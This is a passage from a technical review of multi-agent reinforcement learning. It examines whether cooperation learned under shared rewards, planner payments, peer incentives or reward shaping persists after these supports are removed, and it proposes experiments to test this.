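A frozen policy with memory could still respond to the end of reward sharing if it receives rewards as input. The agent in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) has a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and its inputs include its past rewards. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its internal state changes as rewards arrive, so the agent can still adjust to a new task. If a recurrent policy receives no reward as input and plays the same partners as before, its inputs give it no sign that reward sharing has ended.

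### Testing frozen policies with new partners

Changing the partners shows whether a policy cooperates unconditionally. This test is informative for any frozen system that observes its partner's behaviour, including a language model facing an opponent trained to exploit it. The experimenter should use both a partner that always defects and one that always cooperates. A policy that defects against both is uncooperative, and one that cooperates with both is open to exploitation. A reciprocal policy cooperates more with the cooperator than with the defector.

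*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests agents on Melting Pot, a set of 21 multi-agent games with over 80 test scenarios. Each scenario puts the trained agents among unfamiliar ones and allows no further learning. In the game Clean Up, for example, one of the unfamiliar agents cleans only if others are cleaning. Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on individual rewards, and "prosocial" versions of each on rewards shared across the group.

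In the Stag Hunt game, two of the three prosocial types scored about as well as their selfish counterparts when playing with the partners they had trained with. With unfamiliar partners, they scored closer to an agent that acts at random. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned only to cooperate during training, which let defectors exploit them. Across all the games, the prosocial agents did worse overall than the selfish ones. The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random.

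Melting Pot averages the individual rewards of all the tested agents in a scenario, so a group could score well even if one member did all the cleaning. The unfamiliar partners usually earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, which fits with the prosocial agents being generous and sometimes exploited.

Training against varied partners can teach an agent to tell them apart. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma trained against a mixture of other learners and simple fixed policies. They learned to identify a partner's strategy and adapt to it within an episode, and they came to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up in mutual defection. The study compared training methods and did not remove any support afterwards, but it suggests that a policy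 needs to be trained against defectors before it can respond sensibly to them in a frozen test.

### Randomized uncertain social preferences

Baker (2020) uses all three ways of making a test of frozen policies informative. His policies observe the reward-sharing scheme, have recurrent memory, and face fixed cooperators and defectors as well as copies of themselves. He calls the training method randomized uncertain social preferences.

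At the start of each training episode, the method randomly divides the agents into groups. Every possible list of group sizes is equally likely, including the one in which each agent is alone. Agents share rewards only within their group. The method draws a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of agents in a group and for each agent's weight on itself, then rescales each row of the sharing matrix M to add up to 1. If the numbers drawn are 0.9 for an agent's weight on itself and 0.3 for its weight on its partner, the agent's sharing weight w is 0.25.

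Each agent sees only a noisy copy of the matrix. The amount of noise varies by agent and by matrix entry, up to a maximum called σ_max. An agent sees the noise levels for its own copy but not for its partner's. Baker reasoned that an agent unsure whether its partner is a teammate has to judge by the partner's actions, and so should learn to react to them.

Two agents can be grouped in only two ways, as one pair or as two single agents. Under this rule, they are entirely selfish in half of their training episodes, although they usually cannot tell because of the noise. Evaluating them with M set to the identity and no noise therefore removes the sharing without taking the policies outside the situations they were trained in.

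### Reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Baker set R = 2, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 4. Greed and fear are both 2, so in a single round cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/3. Each training episode had a 0.1 chance of ending after every step, which left a 0.9 chance of another round. For these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation without any reward sharing when that chance is at least 1/2.

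Every evaluation episode lasted exactly ten steps. A selfish agent that knew this would defect throughout, for the reason given earlier. But the policies had trained on episodes of random length, and they observed the step number but not the episode's length. Because they were frozen, they also couldn't learn the length during evaluation.

Baker averaged the results over ten independent runs. Unlike the selfish baseline, agents trained with randomised reward sharing cooperated with copies of themselves in the selfish evaluation, and they learned to do so faster when σ_max was higher. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned some reciprocity.

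Baker's experiments with what he calls hard teams, whose members share rewards equally, are the most relevant to ordinary team rewards. When he trained agents with hard teams and no uncertainty, reciprocity never emerged, even by a lenient standard. He counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected just once more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. Reciprocity plausibly failed to emerge because these agents always knew whether they were sharing rewards. They could learn to cooperate when the matrix showed a teammate and defect when it showed none, without paying attention to what the partner did.

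The kind of uncertainty also mattered. When both agents received identical noise and uncertainty levels, they ended up always defecting. When they had the same uncertainty levels but separate noise, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Baker also had each agent play an old version of the policy 10% of the time, and found this extremely important for stable reciprocity.

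In a three-agent version, agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. Agents trained with uncertainty defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator, even when they had only watched that opponent play others. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this.

### Why the agents still cooperated

One NeurIPS referee of Baker's paper asked why agents kept cooperating when they were selfish and certain of it, since they might have learned in training that selfish agents defect. The referee suggested that an agent might still think it possible that its partner is uncertain and believes they are on a team. Baker gave a similar explanation in his reply. In training, selfish agents that were certain of their own preferences were sometimes paired with selfish agents that were uncertain of theirs, so they saw partners both cooperate and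 defect. For agents trained without noise, he thought the gradual range from high to low reward sharing might have helped. He presented both explanations as intuitions and tested neither directly.

Some theory supports the first explanation. Baker cites 1982 work by Kreps and colleagues showing that rational players often cooperate in a fixed-length Prisoner's Dilemma if they are unsure of each other's payoffs or strategy. He also reports informally that, in most of his environments, agents did better in the selfish game when their input indicated maximum uncertainty, even though he had added no noise. If cooperation in the evaluation depends on doubt about the partner, it is partly a product of the training distribution, and agents that kept playing the selfish game might lose that doubt.

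### Team formation, Cleanup and Harvest

Baker ran the same kind of comparison in larger games. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and scored 0. Agents trained with randomised sharing formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode.

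Oasis is a simulated physical world with three agents and enough food for two. Agents get 1 point for each step they survive and lose 100 when they die. With randomised sharing, they earned more and died less often than selfish learners, and at σ_max = 1 one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Two agents had learned to keep the third away from the food, so cooperation here means forming a coalition rather than benefiting the whole group. Agents trained in a fixed team of two did better still, so the learned coalitions were imperfect. The meta-review of Baker's conference submission judged the Oasis results weak and the method's robustness unclear.

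In Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with randomised sharing reached total rewards comparable to those of earlier published methods, while the selfish baseline did poorly. Uncertainty made no important difference. Baker reports only total reward for these games and no tests against fixed defectors, so the agents may have been reciprocal or simply generous. One referee also asked whether a few agents did most of the cleaning, which cannot be determined from the totals.

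### No further training on individual rewards

Neither these experiments nor the additional ones in Baker's appendices continue training after the sharing ends. The policies had learned to act under many reward schemes, including the selfish game. The study therefore supports the claim that, among policies that take their incentives as input, some cooperate and retaliate when that input shows no sharing. It doesn't test whether the same agents would keep cooperating if they then trained only in the selfish game.

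Further training could change the agents' behaviour in at least two ways. Agents that always met selfish partners would no longer have a reason to treat a partner as a possible teammate. And if every episode lasted ten steps, agents that observe the step number could learn to defect at the tenth step, and then at earlier ones. To test this, an experimenter could load Baker's final policies, fix M at the identity with no noise, and continue training with episodes of random length, while also training copies that keep the randomised sharing. Repeating the runs with ten-step episodes would show how much the known ending contributed to any decline in cooperation.

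## Letting the agents keep learning on their own rewards

Baker's agents stopped learning before he tested them, so his tests don't show whether their cooperation would survive further training. The clearest experiment on this question comes from Baumann and colleagues. For 4,000 episodes, a planning agent gave two learners extra rewards for cooperating. The researchers then switched the planning agent off and let the learners continue for another 4,000 episodes on the game's own rewards. The experiment removed an added reward rather than a shared one, but the test has the same form because the agents keep learning after the incentives return to those of the original game.

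### How the planning agent works

The planning agent aims to raise the learners' total score in the original game. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't help much, because a payment affects that total only by changing what the learners do after their next update.

The planning agent therefore looks one learning step ahead:

1. It predicts each learner's next update, Δθ. This is the step size times the slope, with respect to θ, of the learner's own score plus payments.
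2. It multiplies Δθ by the slope of the total score with respect to θ, which estimates how much the update will change the total.
3. It adds up these estimates for both learners and adjusts its payments to make the sum larger.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total score is 2 + 2(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the learners' probabilities of cooperating. The total rises whenever either learner cooperates more, so the planning agent always shifts its payments in favour of cooperation. If the payments favour cooperating over defecting by d points, the slope for a learner changes from −p(1 − p) to (d − 1)p(1 − p), so the learner moves towards cooperation once d exceeds 1.

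The calculation uses the learners' exact scores and gradients. When Baumann and colleagues replaced these with estimates from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached 61.3%, compared with 98.7% for the exact version. They used the exact version for the switch-off experiment.

### Why the payments shrink

The planning agent's objective includes a small penalty on the rewards and fines it hands out, so it favours the incentive that works with the fewest points. If a learner cooperates with probability *p*, rewarding each cooperative action with *a* points uses *ap* points per round on average, and fining each defection *a* points uses *a*(1 − *p*). Either one makes cooperating more attractive by *a* points. Rewards use a third as many points as fines at the learners' starting point of *p* = 0.25, but 99 times as many at *p* = 0.99.

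The planning agent began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once the learners cooperated reliably. As defections became rare, the amount of reward and punishment it handed out fell towards zero.

The threat of a fine has to stay in place. A fine of 1.5 cuts a lone defector's payoff from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If a learner defects once in 100 rounds, the fines average only 0.015 points per round, but removing them would again make defecting more rewarding than cooperating. Low average fines are therefore not evidence that agents no longer need the threat.

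A shared reward that averages the scores also changes nothing while both agents cooperate, and matters only when one of them tries defecting.

### What happened after the switch-off

Comparisons across games need a measure that allows for how much agents cooperate without any support. Retained cooperation does this:

retained cooperation = (after removal − never supported) / (supported − never supported)

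A value of 0% means the agents ended up where they would have been without the support, and 100% means they kept everything it added. The table gives the rate of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | Never supported | Planning agent on | After switch-off | Retained cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% | about 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | about 53% |
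| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | about 100% |

Cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, the one game of the three in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without the payments. The measure divides by the amount of cooperation the support added, so it becomes unreliable when that amount is close to zero. Experimenters should therefore also report the three underlying rates.

The Chicken result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points, and cooperation may still have been falling when training ended. Near full cooperation, a learner gains only half a point by defecting in Chicken, compared with one point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its gradient towards defection is about half as large. The learners that never had a planning agent earned a total of 5.44, close to the 5.5 that one cooperator and one defector earn together. With more training, the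 pairs that had one might have reached the same outcome, so 53% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of cooperation that lasts in Chicken.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, retained cooperation is about 15% when calculated from individual actions, but only 0.5% when calculated from mutual cooperation. The total score after the switch-off averaged 2.60, which means that the learners cooperated about 15% of the time on average. However, both learners cooperated in only 0.48% of rounds. If the two learners in each pair had cooperated equally often, that figure would have been at least 2%, so in some runs one learner must have cooperated much more than its partner.

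The experiment lacks some of the controls described earlier. No learners kept the planning agent for the second 4,000 episodes, and the never-supported learners trained for only 4,000 episodes in total. These gaps matter little for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation almost vanished, as the payoffs predict. A more important limit is that the learners had one parameter each and no memory. They could not retaliate, so the experiment doesn't show whether reciprocity would have survived.

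Baumann and colleagues also tested a planning agent that could only move reward from one learner to the other, which is closer to reward sharing. Mutual cooperation reached 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98.9% in Chicken, but 69.2% in Stag Hunt, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce those Stag Hunt figures. Baumann and colleagues do not report switching off the planning agent in this version, or in a ten-agent Prisoner's Dilemma where it also established cooperation.

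### How long cooperation can take to unravel

A toy calculation for the one-parameter learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how long a continued-learning test might need to be. The learner's parameter θ is the log-odds of cooperating, and its slope on individual rewards is −p(1 − p), as before. Measure time t as the number of updates multiplied by the step size, and treat the updates as continuous. Then:

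dθ/dt = −p(1 − p) = −1 / (2 + 2 cosh θ)

If the learner starts with log-odds x, the time it takes to fall to even odds is:

t = 2x + 2 sinh(x)

For a learner that almost always cooperates, this is slightly more than the odds of cooperating. At odds of 99 to 1, for example, it takes about 108 units of time.

| Starting probability of cooperating | Log-odds x | Time to fall to one half | Updates at a step size of 0.01 |
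|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 13 | 1,328 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 108 | 10,818 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1,013 | 101,281 |

The cooperation rate barely changes for most of this time. A learner that starts with a 99.9% chance of cooperating still has a 99.8% chance halfway through the time it takes to fall to 50%.

The calculation also gives a rough guide to how long the test should be relative to the training before it. If the shared reward was the average of both scores, cooperating was worth 1 point more than defecting during training and is worth 1 point less afterwards, so the learner takes as long to fall back to even odds of cooperating as it took to climb from them. If the shared reward was the sum, cooperating was worth 2 points more during training, and falling back takes twice as long as climbing did. A test a tenth as long as the original training would probably show very little change.

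Cooperation in the 2018 runs fell faster than the toy calculation predicts. At the stated step size of 0.01, 4,000 episodes amount to 40 units of time, after which the calculation predicts about 98% mutual cooperation. In the experiment it was 0.48%. The never-supported learners also moved faster than predicted, ending with individual cooperation near 0.6% instead of 2.6%. A step size about four times larger would roughly fit both results. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the learners used a critic, while the toy calculation assumes plain gradient ascent. Even with the larger step size, the calculation predicts more than 90% mutual cooperation 3,000 episodes after the switch-off, so a slightly shorter experiment might easily have missed the collapse.

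This slowness is a known property of softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the standard policy gradient scales the update to an action's score by the action's current probability. An action that has become very unlikely is therefore slow to become likely again, even when it is now the best one. The same problem could affect a language model that continues training on its own reward.

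Hennes and colleagues give an example in which a learner plays matching pennies with an added third action that always loses. Its opponent chooses heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The gap between the learner's score and that of the best fixed action grows in proportion to the length of the game. The gap stays constant for Hedge, an algorithm that adds up each action's payoffs without scaling them by probability.

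With Hedge-style updates, the log-odds of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma fall at a constant rate, and the probability of cooperating falls from 0.99 to one half in 4.6 time units instead of 108. But these updates also raise the log-odds faster while cooperation earns more reward than defection. After the same amount of training with shared rewards, the learner may therefore start its decline from much higher log-odds.

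Recording the log-odds of cooperation as well as its rate makes a slow decline easier to detect. An experimenter can also start some copies of the agents at a lower rate of cooperation, such as 0.9, by reducing the policy's score for cooperating. These copies should soon defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but return to near-full cooperation in Stag Hunt.

### Exploration after the switch

Agents need to try defecting to discover that it now earns them more reward, so a test with very little exploration can make cooperation look more durable than it is. Too much exploration causes other problems.

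Random actions lower the measured rate of cooperation even if the agents' policies stay the same. If two agents that always cooperate choose at random 10% of the time, each defects in 5% of rounds, and they cooperate together in about 90%. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) reports a similar effect in the Coin Game, where an agent harms its partner by taking coins of the partner's colour. When the researchers made trained prosocial agents act more randomly, the agents avoided those coins less reliably and the group's total reward fell. To separate such effects from learning, an experimenter can pause training at intervals and test frozen copies of the agents with random actions turned off.

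Exploration can also change what agents learn. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 900 agents on a grid played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four nearest neighbours. A single Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each action, controlled all the agents. The researchers varied greed and fear together, along with the amount of randomness during training. They then turned off learning and measured cooperation at the same low level of randomness in every condition, averaging over 30 seeds.

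Cooperation fell as either exploration or the incentive to defect increased. With little exploration, it stayed high even when the payoffs favoured defection fairly strongly. As exploration increased, the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting converged until they were almost equal. When the researchers let agents observe both the exploration level and the stage of training, cooperation no longer declined with more exploration. They concluded that agents had struggled partly because they could not observe how learning was changing their neighbours' behaviour.

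These agents trained from scratch and never had a support such as shared rewards removed, so the study doesn't show that renewed exploration would end established cooperation. But it makes exploration a plausible alternative explanation when cooperation collapses after a switch to individual rewards, particularly if all the agents share one network.

If two agents play tit-for-tat, one random defection can set off a series of retaliations. Exploration could therefore disrupt cooperation even in a repeated game where the payoffs support it. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can do better because they stop the retaliation from escalating.

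### What carries over from the old reward

Changing the reward doesn't clear what the learning algorithm has stored. Old value estimates, saved experience and optimiser settings can affect the result for some time after the switch.

Suppose a learner with p = 0.99 has a cooperating partner, and its critic still predicts the sum of both scores. Every reward falls short of the prediction, so each update makes the learner less likely to repeat the action it just took, whether it cooperated or defected. With an accurate critic, cooperative rounds change nothing and a defection makes further defection more likely. Over many rounds, both critics give the same average slope of about −0.01, but in a short run the outdated critic can cause long slides away from cooperation, interrupted by sudden jumps back. Retraining the critic before the policy, as Tang and colleagues did, avoids this.

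Q-learning can give an even more misleading result. Suppose a learner plays single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that keeps cooperating, and always chooses the action with the higher estimated value. If it trained on the sum of both scores, its estimates are 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. On individual rewards, the estimate for cooperating falls towards 3, and the learner tries defecting once that estimate drops below 4. If it trained on the average instead, its estimates are 3 and 2. Cooperating still brings 3, so the learner never tries defecting and never discovers that defecting now brings 4. Without exploration, cooperation therefore appears to last after training on the average but not after training on the sum, even though the two shared rewards rank every outcome the same way.

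Many Q-learning systems also train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes the rewards. The buffer in the exploration study held 90,000 entries, which 900 agents would replace in 100 steps. Two agents would need 45,000 steps, and until then they would keep learning partly from the old shared rewards. The experimenter can avoid this by emptying the buffer when the rewards change or by recalculating the stored rewards.

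Algorithms that average over their whole history adapt even more slowly. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) tests this in rock-paper-scissors by changing the size of one payoff partway through learning. Two methods based on long-run averages slowed down considerably after the first change and even more after a second. The bias from old data shrinks to 1/(n + 1) of its original size after n times as many new steps as old ones. An agent that trained for 4,000 episodes with a shared reward would need another 36,000 to reduce that bias to a tenth.

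The optimiser also carries over information from before the switch, because Adam sizes its updates using running averages of past gradients and their squares. With the common decay rate of 0.999 for the squares, about half the weight still comes from before the switch after 700 updates. If gradients had become very small by the end of supported training and then grow, the first new updates can be several times larger than usual. Resetting the optimiser in both learning arms prevents a difference in its state from being mistaken for an effect of the reward.

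Removing a shared reward can also change the scale of the rewards. If two agents each score 3 for mutual cooperation and trained on the sum of their scores, each agent's reward falls from 6 to 3 when they switch to their own rewards. With seven equally successful agents, it falls to a seventh of its previous value. Training on the average instead of the sum keeps this reward the same.

Rescaling the rewards can reduce cooperation even when agents can still reward one another for cooperating. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), Altmann, Phan and colleagues tested LIO, a method in which agents learn to reward one another, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. LIO produced high cooperation with the original payoffs, but much less when they multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor. Greed and fear were still positive, so the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Altmann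 and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that the incentives LIO learns depend on the absolute size of the rewards.

### Cleanup, Harvest and the Coin Game

A limited search found no published experiment that trained agents on a shared reward in Cleanup, Harvest or the Coin Game, then switched them to individual rewards and continued training. The closest studies either compare agents trained with and without shared rewards or change something other than the reward.

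In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin was the partner's colour. With a sharing weight of w, taking a partner's coin changes an agent's training reward by 1 − 3w, which is a loss of half a point at w = 1/2 and a gain of 1 point at w = 0. Unless the partner retaliates, agents that learned to leave these coins alone have an incentive to start taking them once sharing ends.

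Training comparisons fit this account. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to take only their own colour, and the group's total reward stayed at zero. Prosocial agents learned to avoid the other colour and scored much higher. None of the prosocial agents went on to train on individual rewards.

Gemp and colleagues come closer to observing what happens when sharing weakens. Their agents learn how much weight to give to their own and each other's rewards while they learn to play. In one Coin Game run, the agents learned to cooperate, defected for a while, then cooperated again. Both agents' weights shifted sharply towards their own rewards while they defected. Similar swings between cooperation and defection appeared under various training settings. This is consistent with cooperation depending on continued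 sharing, but the algorithm changed the weights itself, so the run doesn't show whether the shift in weights caused the defection or the defection caused the shift.

Baumann tested the planning agent in a 3 × 3 version of the Coin Game, with five runs of 250,000 episodes. Total reward was somewhat above zero, the expected total for purely greedy agents, but some runs produced only a little cooperation, and in one run an agent's reward was far below zero. He doesn't report switching the planning agent off, and the result would have been hard to interpret with so little cooperation to lose.

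For Harvest, the most relevant evidence is the collapse, described earlier, that Willis and colleagues saw when a fifth agent joined a group training on individual rewards. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit, while the group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's share of the loss shrinks as the group grows. Overharvesting increased the agents' rewards at first but left them all worse off once they all did it. So agents in Harvest can unlearn restraint when their incentives change, although here the change was in group size and the agents had never shared rewards.

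Clean Up needs a careful baseline because selfish agents also do some cleaning. In a recording of agents trained only on individual rewards, three of the seven cleaned at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. Willis and colleagues classed some policies as cooperative and others as defecting. Both kinds usually cleaned, but the cooperative ones typically started at a lower level of pollution. Agents that still clean after sharing ends may therefore be doing only what selfish agents would have done. The pollution level at which they start cleaning would be a more useful measure than whether they clean.

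To run the missing test in the same setup, an experimenter could take the seven-agent groups trained at s = 0.29 in Harvest and s = 0.25 in Clean Up, set s to 1, and continue training while control groups keep sharing. The test should last at least as long as one of the original training stages. Willis and colleagues lowered s in small steps partly to stop agents from forgetting useful skills when the reward changed. For the same reason, the test could compare a sudden switch with a gradual one. If agents stop cleaning only after the sudden switch, they may have lost a skill rather than responded to the new incentives.

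## Withdrawing reward shaping, peer incentives and team rewards

How agents behave after reward shaping, peer incentives or team rewards are withdrawn depends on the rewards that remain. If the task still rewards the whole team, an agent gains nothing by failing to cooperate. If agents were rewarding one another for cooperating, ending those incentives returns them to the original game, where defecting may bring a higher reward. When a designer splits a team reward into individual rewards, the result depends on whether agents still receive any reward for helping.

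### Shaping that fades while the team is still paid

In Overcooked, two agents cook in a shared kitchen. To score, they must put three ingredients in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the dish on a plate and deliver it. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a correct delivery earns the team 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Untrained agents rarely complete the sequence, so designers add small rewards for actions along the way, such as picking up an ingredient.

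Jing and colleagues reduce these shaped rewards linearly to zero:

training reward = team reward + α(t) × shaped reward, where α(t) = max(0, 1 − t / 15,000,000)

Here t is the number of training steps completed. The shaped rewards have full weight at the start, half weight after 7.5 million steps and none after 15 million. Training then continues for another 15 million steps on the team reward alone, so the agents keep learning after the shaped rewards are removed, although this all happens within a single training run.

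Once the shaping is removed, both agents receive the same reward, so neither can gain by making the other worse off. If they have found the best joint policy, neither can gain by changing its own part. Performance can still fall without defection, for example if the agents lose a skill that only the shaped rewards were reinforcing.

The published scores don't show whether performance fell. The benchmark used these agents as partners for new learners, and kept only checkpoints that averaged more than 20 points. The dataset's average final score of about 40, equal to two correct deliveries, comes from the new learners, and only from records selected for high scores and large improvement. Those learners may have trained without shaping for 45 million steps or not at all, because the shaping ended after 15 million of their 60 million steps according to the text, but after all 60 million according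 to the table of settings.

A proper test would take little extra work, because the benchmark's training procedure saves five checkpoints at even intervals during each partner's training. An experimenter could score each checkpoint on deliveries alone, see whether the score drops as the shaping ends, and compare the results with those of a control group that keeps the shaping.

### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

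An ordinary bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. If picking up a plate earns 2 points, an agent can pick one up, put it down and repeat. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

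Suppose the potential is 2 while the agent holds a plate and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The agent earns 1.98 points for picking up the plate. If it puts the plate down on the next step, it loses 2 points, or 1.98 after discounting, so it gains nothing by repeating the two actions.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No agent's actions affect this total, so it changes the value of all of an agent's policies by the same amount. The best policy against any given partners therefore stays the best, and the game keeps the same Nash equilibria. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the single-agent version in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Devlin and Kudenko extended it to games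 with several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011).

Devlin and Kudenko also found that shaping changes how agents explore, and so can change which joint policy they settle on. In a grid-based Stag Hunt, for example, a potential that rises as the hunters approach the stag might lead them to hunt it together when they would otherwise have settled for hares. If the shaping were then removed, neither hunter would have a reason to abandon the stag. Devlin and Kudenko compared learners with and without shaping, but did not test removing it after training.

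Two practical details matter for a removal test:

- A critic trained with this shaping learns to predict V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is the value of the state without shaping. When the shaping ends, the experimenter can correct the critic by adding Φ(s) to its predictions.
- If an episode stops while the potential is above zero, a term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, where T is the episode's length and s_T its last state. This term can change the agents' incentives. At γ = 0.99, its weight is about 0.02 after 400 steps but 0.90 after ten, so the designer should set the final potential to zero, especially in short games.

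### Agents that learn to pay one another

The planning agent described earlier paid learners from outside the game. In Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, the agents pay each other. Each has its usual policy and a second network that decides how much to pay the others, based on what it observes and what they do. This method is LIO, mentioned earlier, and it repeats three steps:

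1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its own reward plus any payments from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase that total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies. Each then adjusts its payments in the direction that increases its own reward from the game, less a small charge for paying.

The penalty for giving incentives affects only the network that sets them. The giving agent's policy loses no reward, so an incentive adds reward to the game instead of moving it from one agent to another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the penalty was zero.

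Yang and colleagues also derive how payments affect learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma where greed and fear both equal 1. For agents without memory, each update changes the recipient's probability of cooperating in proportion to

payment for cooperating − payment for defecting − 1

Cooperation therefore rises only while the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1. If an experimenter sets both payments to zero, the expression becomes −1 and cooperation falls with every update. Yang and colleagues did not run this test. Their agents could see both players' moves from the previous round, so they might have learned to retaliate, and only removing the payments would show whether they had.

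Peer rewards can also lead only one agent to cooperate. When an LIO agent played an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The partner earned −3 from the game and could have earned −2 by defecting too, so without the peer rewards it would have reason to stop cooperating.

In the Escape Room, a second test game, one agent must pull a lever so that another can leave through a door. Leaving earns 10 points and pulling the lever loses 1. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, while ordinary learners never found a cooperative solution. Incentives to the agent that left through the door shrank to almost nothing during training, but the agent at the lever was still receiving them at the end. The experiment therefore never showed cooperation without incentives, and without them the agent at the lever would score higher by staying where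 it was.

In a small version of Cleanup, one LIO agent did most of the cleaning while the other collected most of the apples and rewarded it. Agents trained without these incentives also cleaned, but then competed for the apples. Late in training, the LIO agent that collected apples began to reward its partner even when the partner's cleaning beam missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suggest that it stopped distinguishing misses from hits because its partner rarely missed by then. Incentives can thus become less accurate while still in place, which is another reason to include a control group that keeps them.

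All these results compare separate runs with and without payments. An experimenter could test removal by setting every payment to zero and letting the policies keep learning. In the Escape Room, even a test with frozen policies could be informative, because agents observe the total payments made to others during the episode.

### Gifts and the incentive to stop giving

Gifting is a simpler scheme in which a policy can choose to give reward to another agent as one of its actions. Yang and colleagues cite Lupu and Precup's *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) as evidence that it can improve cooperation during some phases of training. In their own Escape Room experiments, agents with a gift action sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs. Each gift reduced the giver's reward by the amount the recipient gained. The giver lost this reward immediately,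 but any change in the recipient's behaviour came many updates later, so ordinary reinforcement learning had trouble connecting the two.

Gifts that move reward between agents also create a second dilemma. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier table, and suppose each agent gives its partner 1.5 points whenever the partner cooperates. If both cooperate, the gifts cancel out and each still earns 3. A lone defector earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. But an agent that cooperates and stops giving earns 4.5, because it still receives its partner's gift. If both agents learn to stop giving, defecting again earns more than cooperating. The agents could therefore remove the incentive to cooperate without any change by the experimenter.

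Yang and colleagues did not test disabling gifts after agents had learned to cooperate, and they describe no such test in earlier gifting work. A test of this kind should record how often agents give before gifts are disabled, because disabling gifts will change nothing if agents have already stopped giving and still cooperate.

### Payments that lose their value

The closest experiments to withdrawing peer incentives come from Altmann and colleagues, who changed the size of the game's rewards during training. One of the methods they tested, MATE, uses tokens of a fixed size x. Each agent gains 2x when both cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector loses x and the cooperator gains x. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when x is at least (T − R)/3, and cooperating against a defector is at least as good as defecting when x is at least P − S.

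In their Prisoner's Dilemma, greed, fear and the token all start at 1. In one experiment, the game's rewards grew steadily to five times their original size over 4,000 rounds of training, while the token stayed the same. By the payoffs above, mutual cooperation stopped being an equilibrium halfway through, once the rewards had more than tripled, because the token was then too small to offset the gain from defecting.

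MATE produced much less cooperation under this schedule than with constant rewards. This suggests that weakening a reward can have much the same effect as removing it, but the evidence comes from comparing separate runs. The agents also started untrained, and almost from the beginning the token was too small to make cooperating against a defector worthwhile, so some agents may never have learned to cooperate.

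Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, does not use fixed incentives. An agent whose reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus the reported reward. With two agents, the first adds the reply to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. In the earlier table's Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector reports 4, and a partner that has been averaging 0 replies with −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Altmann and colleagues note in a shorter version of the work that these adjustments scale with the game's rewards. Cooperation under DRIVE persisted when the rewards changed, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero.

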